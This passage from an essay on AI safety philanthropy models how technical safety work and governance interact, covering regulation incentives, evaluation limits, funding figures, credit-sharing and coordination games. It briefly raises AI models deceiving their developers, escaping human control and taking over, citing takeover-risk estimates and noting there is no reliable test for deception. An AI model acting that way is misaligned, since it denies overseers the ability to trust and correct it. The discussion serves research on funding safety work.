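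Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the downstream firm alone. The product was already safer than that, but the rule makes it slightly less safe, because the provider stops doing safety work once it knows the downstream firm must reach 0.49 by itself. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and the downstream firm's falls almost to zero. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 can't make the product less safe than it was without regulation.

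Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of the simple game where the companies share the revenue, at least one weak rule of this kind backfires. Under such a rule, the total derivative dT/dG is negative because the provider withdraws more safety work than the downstream firm adds.

Regulating both companies can avoid this. If the provider has to bring safety to 0.5 and the downstream firm has to bring it to 1, each adds 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.25. The product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies are better off. They couldn't have achieved this by promising to do their share, because each would have gained by doing less. The rules let each company rely on the other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

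The paper also considers both the safety and the performance of products. According to its abstract, well-placed rules can improve both. In its main illustration, which has one provider and three downstream firms, rules for both the provider and the firms improve safety but leave performance unchanged.

Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy (2026) finds in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that weak rules don't backfire. In Tsoy's model, several downstream firms compete, and the provider invests in safety before it negotiates their fees. The provider's work makes the model safer for every firm, but the fees don't pay it for the full benefit, so it may invest too little even without regulation. Competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. A minimum standard for either the provider or the downstream firms raises investment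 in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference in findings partly to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. But a strict standard lowers profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Both models give a funder reason to look at the provider. In one, a badly placed rule lets the provider stop doing safety work, and in the other, the market never pays it enough to do all the safety work that would be worthwhile. However, neither model is about catastrophe. Tsoy limits the analysis to less serious errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Buyers notice and pay for that kind of safety, but a company's revenue may not depend on whether its model could escape human control. Downstream firms may also be unable to correct a dangerous model once it is built, which would make a rule that applied only to them even less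 useful.

### Rules that depend on measurement

Many rules also depend on technical work that the regulated companies may not have done. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that it was unclear how to do such evaluations comprehensively and reliably, and that no evaluations existed for many kinds of risk. Methods have improved since then, as FAR.AI's jailbreak tests show, but those tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, not whether the model would deceive its developers.

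The same problem affects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests, but if the tests miss a danger, the auditor will probably miss it too.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that a law blocks any model that fails a test. A poor test catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 20% of the safe ones, so the law blocks 6 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. A better test catches 90% and wrongly fails 5%, so the law blocks 9 dangerous models and 4 or 5 safe ones. The better test makes the law more effective, which is a positive cross effect. Most of the models that fail the poor test are safe, so the better test also makes the law easier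 to pass and keep, a reaction that here works in the funder's favour.

A law that relies on a poor test could also be worse than no law. Without the law, companies might hold back 5 of the 10 dangerous models on their own judgement. If the law leads them to release any model that passes, and the test catches only 3 of the dangerous ones, 7 reach the market instead of 5.

Redwood Research has a more general doubt about rules that cap the risk a company may impose, which in principle would lead companies to look for the cheapest way to reduce the real risk. It expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which governments would never knowingly allow. If a company were certified as below a much lower limit, Redwood Research would therefore suspect that the assessment was wrong. This argument depends on its high estimate of the risk, but assessors would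 face some of the same pressure to understate the risk even if the true figure were 1%.

Better measurement can lower the risk even without a law. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a lab that believes researchers have done twice as much safety work as they have. In the earlier example, with S at 2 and k at 1, the lab would then choose a C of 3 instead of 1, and its chance of survival would be 22% instead of 61%. An evaluation that corrected the mistake would raise that chance by 39 percentage points without making any system safer at a given level of capability. Such research encourages a lab to take more risk only if it shows that the danger is smaller than the lab believed.

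Measurement also affects whether competitors can trust each other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Reuel and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had a method for verifying whether a company was training a large model. One possible solution they mentioned was chips that limit or report their own computations. Such chips, if reliable, would provide one form of the verification that Dafoe thought could make international coordination easier.

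## Why holding the other input fixed can mislead funders

What a grant achieves depends on other people's work as well as on how developers react. Suppose a funder is deciding whether to pay for a new safety test. By the time the test is ready, a law may require companies to use it, or no company may have any reason to. Yet the usual way to judge the proposal is to ask what the test would add to the world as it is today. The argument that this can mislead funders has five steps:

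1. The fall in the probability of catastrophe depends on both technical safety work, T, and governance work, G.
2. The cross effect is not zero, so the marginal value of each input depends on the level of the other.
3. The funder estimates the value of a grant for one input while holding the other at its present level.
4. When the grant takes effect, the other input will be at a different level, or the funder could have changed that level with a second grant.
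5. The estimate is therefore wrong, and the funder may choose the wrong grants.

The argument fails if the effects of the two inputs simply add up. If they don't, the size of the error depends on the size of the grants. The gain from two grants, t for technical work and g for governance work, is

gain from t alone + gain from g alone + interaction

and for small grants and a smooth production function, the interaction is roughly the cross effect multiplied by t and by g. If both grants are ten times smaller, the separate gains are about ten times smaller, but the interaction is about a hundred times smaller. The error is therefore mainly a problem for large grants, and it does no harm unless it changes a decision.

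### Two grants that achieve nothing apart

Take the Leontief form min(T, G), with four units of each input. One more unit of technical work adds nothing, because governance is still at 4, and one more unit of governance work adds nothing for the same reason. One more of each raises output from 4 to 5. (All the production functions and values here are illustrations, not estimates.)

A grant-maker with separate technical and governance teams could easily make this mistake. Each team studies its own best proposal, correctly finds that it would achieve nothing by itself, and rejects it. The organisation therefore misses two grants that would have been useful together, because nobody was responsible for looking at both.

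The example depends on the two inputs being exactly level and on the funder knowing it. Suppose instead that technical work is equally likely to be at three or five units, while governance is still at four. A one-unit technical grant now adds one unit if technical work is the scarcer input and nothing if it isn't, so its expected gain is 0.5. The same is true of a one-unit governance grant, and the two together add 1. Uncertainty about which input is scarcer makes these small grants additive, but it doesn't do the same for large ones. A four-unit grant to either input still adds only 0.5 on average, while four units to each add 4. Evaluators are therefore more likely to undervalue a pair of grants if each would double the amount of work in its field.

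### Rankings that go out of date

In the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, √(TG) with T = 4 and G = 1, another unit of governance work adds 0.83 and another unit of technical work adds 0.24, so a funder comparing the two today should choose governance. But if other funders raise G to 9 before either grant takes effect, the governance grant will add only 0.32 and the technical grant 0.71. The funder will have chosen the worse grant by assuming that G would stay at 1.

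Many funders could make this mistake at once. If they all see that governance is scarce and don't know about each other's plans, they may all move their money there and leave technical work as the scarcer input.

Current staffing is also a poor guide to the amount of future work, because organisations take time to hire. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a January 2026 announcement, describes a plan to grow from 15 technical researchers to more than 30 over the following year. Anyone who counted researchers that month would have missed work that funders had already paid for.

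### What funders spend now

Funding in the field is changing quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people and supporting the organisations they work in. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

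The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, which also makes grants, is the widest recent comparison of funders. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026, with the seven smallest funders combined.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI work it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding and policy |
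| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Model safety, defences against biological and cyber threats, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises large donors and runs a fund for frontier AI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia |
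| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Reducing existential risk, including through legal limits on AI |
| Seven others | about $32 million | $138 million | Various |

The totals are about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so giving may have more than tripled in a year. Manifund warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, for example when one funder gives to another. The 2026 figures also include planned giving, such as the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation. By November, the foundation hadn't published the list of AI grants that it said in June it was finalising.

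None of these sources divides the money between technical and governance work. The $58 million difference between the $409 million in Manifund's table and Coefficient Giving's $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding does not measure governance spending. The $409 million is the sum of two funds in a public database that uses different categories and leaves out some grants, including one of $160 million announced in July 2026. The $351 million also includes fieldbuilding, which trains people for both kinds of work.

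The clearest signs of governance money are at Macroscopic, whose only named AI programme is AI governance, and at the Astralis Foundation. Together they may give up to $200 million in 2026, though some of this will pay for other work. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts events in the field's development and classes about 60% of those in 2024–2026 as technical safety. It also finds that governance funding rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but a count of events doesn't measure how the money was divided.

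Philanthropy also funds only part of each input. AI companies pay for a great deal of safety research, and governments pay for regulators and diplomats. So a donor who sees that foundations give less to governance than to technical work can't conclude that there is less governance work in total.

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warned of a possible "funding shock", citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new philanthropic assets could support $37–100 billion of spending a year. Only part of this would go to AI safety, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be twice Manifund's total for 2026. Unless donors know how they will divide that money, a ranking based on the present levels of T and G may soon be out of date.

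### Claiming the same credit twice

Suppose the Leontief form holds, and one funder supplies all four units of technical work while another supplies all four units of governance work. If either funder withdrew, output would fall from 4 to zero. Each can truthfully say that its money made a difference of 4, but their claims add up to 8, twice the actual benefit.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this. It is the average of what a participant adds across every order in which the participants could arrive, one at a time. Here the funder who arrives first adds nothing and the one who arrives second adds 4. Each funder is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets credit for 2. In the earlier example of two complementary grants, worth 2 points and 1 point alone and 6 together, the Shapley shares are 3.5 and 2.5.

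Two funders who decide separately overspend when each counts some of the same benefit as its own. Suppose each funder's work costs the equivalent of 3 units of output. Each expects the other to pay, calculates that its own money will add 4 units, and goes ahead. Together they spend the equivalent of 6 units to get 4.

But a funder can also go wrong by using the Shapley value to decide whether to make a grant. If the technical funder has already spent its money, the governance funder can still produce a benefit of 4 by spending 3, and it should do so even though its Shapley share of 2 is less than its cost. Once the other funder's money is committed, a funder should decide by the difference its own grant makes. If neither has committed, they should compare the total benefit with the total cost. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, for dividing credit in annual reports without double-counting.

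Under the best-shot form, funders tend to claim too little. If output is the higher of T and G and both are 4, removing either funder leaves output at 4. Each funder would therefore claim no credit for the benefit of 4, although each one's Shapley share is 2.

In one real case, several funders could each claim credit for the expansion of FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard. Together they gave more than $30 million, which pays for a new technical governance division and more technical researchers. A funder could justifiably claim the whole expansion only if FAR.AI would have abandoned it without that funder's share. More probably, FAR.AI would have hired fewer people or found the money elsewhere.

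### Neglect without a partner

Many funders, and careers advisers such as 80,000 Hours, look for problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Neglect matters because work on a problem has diminishing returns. The first few researchers in a field take the best opportunities, so one more researcher usually achieves more in a neglected field than in a crowded one.

This reasoning assumes that the fields being compared have similar amounts of the other input. Suppose √(TG) applies separately to two hazards. The first has four units each of technical and governance work, so another unit of technical work adds 0.47. The second has one unit of technical work and 0.04 of governance work, so another unit of technical work adds only 0.08. Technical work on the second hazard is four times as neglected, but an extra unit adds less than a fifth as much because there is almost no governance work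 to go with it.

Some governance work may be neglected because the technical work it depends on has not been done. Reuel and colleagues reported in 2024 that no evaluations existed for many kinds of risk. Few people may have been drafting detailed standards for those evaluations because there was nothing yet to standardise. An early draft could still be worth funding if it led researchers to build the missing evaluations, but the funder would need some reason to expect that. If the technical work and the governance work are both missing, the best grant may pay for both.

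### Schools in Tanzania

Nobody has run an experiment on how technical safety work and governance interact, but there is a good example from education of an experiment that tested two inputs separately and together. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Isaac Mbiti and five colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 350 state primary schools in Tanzania to four groups. In one group, 70 schools received grants of about $6 per pupil a year. In another 70, teachers earned about $3 each time a pupil in the first three grades passed a basic subject test. A further 70 schools received both the grants and the bonuses, and 140 received neither.

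After two years, pupils in schools with grants alone did no better than pupils in schools with neither grants nor bonuses. Some evidence suggested that bonuses alone helped, mainly on the test that determined the payments. In schools with both, scores on a separate test that didn't affect teachers' pay were about 0.23 standard deviations higher than in schools with neither, enough to move an average pupil to roughly the 59th percentile. The separate effects of grants and bonuses added up to only about 0.05, so combining them added about 0.18, a statistically significant interaction.

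An evaluator who tested only the grants would have advised the government to stop paying them. Someone who knew that both programmes mattered could still have wasted most of the money by giving grants to some schools and bonuses to others, because most of the benefit came from having both in the same school. Similarly, a funder who pays for technical work on one hazard and governance work on another may get none of the added benefit of combining the two.

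The analogy with AI is reasonable, because textbooks and safety methods both do little good unless somebody has a reason to use them well, and bonuses and regulations can both supply that reason. But the trial shows only that a strong interaction is possible, not that AI safety has one or how large it would be. Unlike the schools, the leading AI developers are few, and they react to one another as they race. Researchers could also measure the trial's result by testing pupils, whereas nobody can measure a catastrophe every year.

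### Why trials often miss interactions

Even with hundreds of schools, an interaction is hard to detect. To estimate it in Tanzania, the researchers took the gain from adding grants where teachers had bonuses and subtracted the gain from adding grants where they didn't. This calculation uses four groups of schools, and each group adds some random error. Judging only by the number of schools in each group, the estimate of the interaction had about one and a half times the error of a comparison between one programme and no programme.

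For this reason, researchers often leave the interaction out. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) calls this the short model. It assumes that each programme has the same effect whether or not the other is present, so it can use the whole sample to estimate each effect. The estimates are more precise if the assumption is true, but can be badly wrong if it is false. The long model includes the interaction and is valid in both cases, but it needs more data.

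Muralidharan and colleagues found 27 experiments of this type in the top five economics journals between 2007 and 2017, of which 19 used the short model. When they added the interactions, more than half of the results lost statistical significance. The published evidence for those results was therefore weaker than it looked, although the results weren't necessarily false, since the long model is less precise.

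For the complementary grants worth 2 points and 1 point alone, the short model would estimate effects of 3.5 and 2.5 points if the four groups were of equal size. These estimates equal the Shapley shares, because both methods average each grant's effect with and without the other. They divide the credit fairly, but a funder who paid for only one grant would get 1.5 points less than the estimate.

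With four equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a short-model effect. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times. For example, a study of how a free safety tool and a reporting rule combine among companies that use AI would need about 500 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation. This might be possible with ordinary businesses but not with frontier developers, because there are only a few. A small study that found no interaction between technical and governance work would therefore be poor evidence that their effects are additive.

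### Funders who wait for one another

Even if two funders know their grants would work well together, each may hesitate to go first. Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game, a version of the weakest-link rule in which effort above the group's minimum lowers a player's own payoff. Goeree and Holt interpret the game as production in which people's contributions are perfect complements, as in the Leontief form.

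The best-known experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In each round, every player chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In the main version, each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

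Van Huyck and colleagues ran this version with seven groups of 14 to 16 people for ten rounds. Nearly a third of players chose 7 in the first round, but the minimum soon fell to 1 in every group and stayed there. By the last round, over 70% of players were choosing 1. The players had no conflict of interest, since all of them would have preferred everyone to choose 7, but each needed to trust everyone else to do so.

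Group size matters because of the payoffs. A player who goes up by one pays an extra 10 cents and gains 20 cents only if nobody else is holding the minimum down, so going up is worth it when the chance of that is above one half. If each other player is independently 95% likely to go up, the chance is 95% with one other player but only 46% with fifteen. In the same experiment, most pairs who stayed together settled on 7, while players who got a new partner each round coordinated less reliably. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six and also found that the smaller groups coordinated more easily.

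AI safety funders are closer to the pairs than to the large groups. Manifund lists thirteen funders, but Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the expected money and could pay for both kinds of work itself. Some funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, provided $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Funders can also talk to each other, which the players couldn't. Contributions within each kind of work add up, so one small funder who gives nothing doesn't reduce the total to zero.

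Still, funders may hold back when a large grant would be wasted without a partner. Goeree and Holt found that people put in less effort when it cost more, even though the cost didn't change which outcomes were stable. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, most players chose 7, the highest effort level, but the groups fell back to 1, the lowest, after the cost returned.

A funder can also protect itself by promising to pay only if a partner does. According to Manifund, the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund, on the condition that other funders contribute $10 million. He has also offered at least $5 million towards a prize for safety inspections between AI laboratories, and another $5 million to match other donors at a fixed rate. A technical funder could promise to pay for a test if a governance funder pays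 to get companies to use it.

### When marginal reasoning works

For most donors, holding the other input fixed is a sensible approximation. It gives the right answer if the grant is small, the production function is smooth near the relevant levels, and the donor has correctly forecast the other input. The table starts from T = 4 and G = 4 and shows how the first two conditions affect the answer.

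| Form | One more unit of one input | One more unit of each | Four more units of one input | Four more units of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.47 | 1 | 1.66 | 4 |
| CES, σ = ½ | 0.44 | 1 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Leontief | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

When σ is ½, substitution is quite difficult, but two separate estimates for one-unit grants still add up to 0.89, close to the true gain of 1. With four-unit grants, they add up to 2.67, a third less than the true gain of 4. One unit is a quarter of the existing work in this example, and very few donors make grants that large. But even a donor with $100,000 can't ignore what Coefficient Giving is about to do, because the donor's grant may be small while the other input changes a lot.

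Forecasting the other input also means considering a range of levels, because the average can be misleading. Under the model √(TG) with T = 4, suppose governance is equally likely to stay at 1 or rise to 9. At the average forecast of 5, another unit of technical work adds 0.53 and another unit of governance work adds 0.43, which favors the technical grant. Averaging the gains from the two cases instead gives 0.47 for the technical grant and 0.58 for the governance grant. The governance grant is therefore the better choice overall, because it adds so much if governance stays at 1.

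When technical work and governance are complements, a funder can achieve more by funding only the scarcer one, although complementarity is sometimes given as a reason for every funder to support both. With T = 4 and G = 1, a funder with two units to spend can raise √(TG) from 2 to 3.46 by putting everything into governance, but only to 3.16 by dividing the money equally. Under the Leontief form, spending everything on governance raises output from 1 to 3, while an equal split raises it to 2. The case for funding only the scarcer input until it is no longer scarce gets stronger as complementarity increases.

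The outcome depends on the total amount of each kind of work, whoever pays for it. A funder who gives only to governance may be doing what a good overall balance requires if others are paying for the research. Specialising also lets a funder hire staff who know one field well. Supporting both can make sense if the inputs are already well balanced, if the funder is large enough to change which one is scarce, or if a project needs both and nobody else will pay for the missing part.

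### Choosing grants without knowing the production function

A funder can begin by forecasting what the other input will be when the grant takes effect. That depends on what other funders have already promised, how soon organisations can hire, and which laws are likely to pass. The forecast should also include how the grant itself might change the other input, for example by reassuring legislators or leading a company to hire its own researchers.

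Next, the evaluators can look for grants that are worth more together than separately. Twenty proposals make 190 possible pairs, too many to study in detail, but in most pairs the two grants address different hazards and are unlikely to interact much. For the remaining pairs, the evaluators can estimate the effect of each grant alone and of both together. If most of the benefit depends on having both, the funder can pay for both, find a partner to fund one of them, or offer one grant on the condition that the other is funded.

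To find the binding input, funders could borrow a method from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics*, a 2005 paper by Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco, criticised the practice of giving poor countries long lists of reforms. Governments can't fix everything at once, so the paper advised them to find the constraint that most held back growth. The method starts by asking why private investment is low. If finance is scarce, interest rates should be high and firms should be eager to borrow. If investment is unprofitable, few firms will want to borrow even if credit is cheap. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco thought Brazil was closer to the first case and El Salvador to the second, so cheaper credit would help Brazil much more.

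AI safety has no interest rate to show which input is scarce, but there are other signs. If good methods exist and developers aren't using them, governance is probably the binding input. If officials want to require a test that nobody can build, the binding input is probably technical work. FAR.AI found that the weaker models were vulnerable to known attacks that other developers already defend against, which suggests that governance is the binding input for that hazard. There is no reliable test for whether a model would deceive its developers, which suggests that technical work is the binding input there. Funders should therefore assess each hazard separately, and reassess it after large grants, because relieving a shortage of one input can make the other the binding one.

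Finally, the funder can check whether the choice depends on the assumed form. Suppose the forecast is T = 6 and G = 3, and the budget will buy either two units of technical work or one of governance work. The table shows each choice's result as a percentage of the best of the three.

| Form | All technical | All governance | Half the money to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable, √(T + G) | 100% | 51% | 76% |
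| Separable, ½√T + ½√G | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| Cobb-Douglas, √(TG) | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Leontief, min(T, G) | 0% | 100% | 50% |

No choice is best in every row. A funder who thought all four forms equally likely would average 73% with technical work alone and 79% with either of the other choices. With probabilities of 10% for the Leontief form and 30% for each of the others, technical work alone would do best, averaging 88%. These averages are rough, because more risk may be at stake under one form than another. The decision depends mainly on how likely it is that extra technical work would be useless without more governance. The funder could investigate this, for example by asking developers which existing safety methods they have chosen not to use and why.
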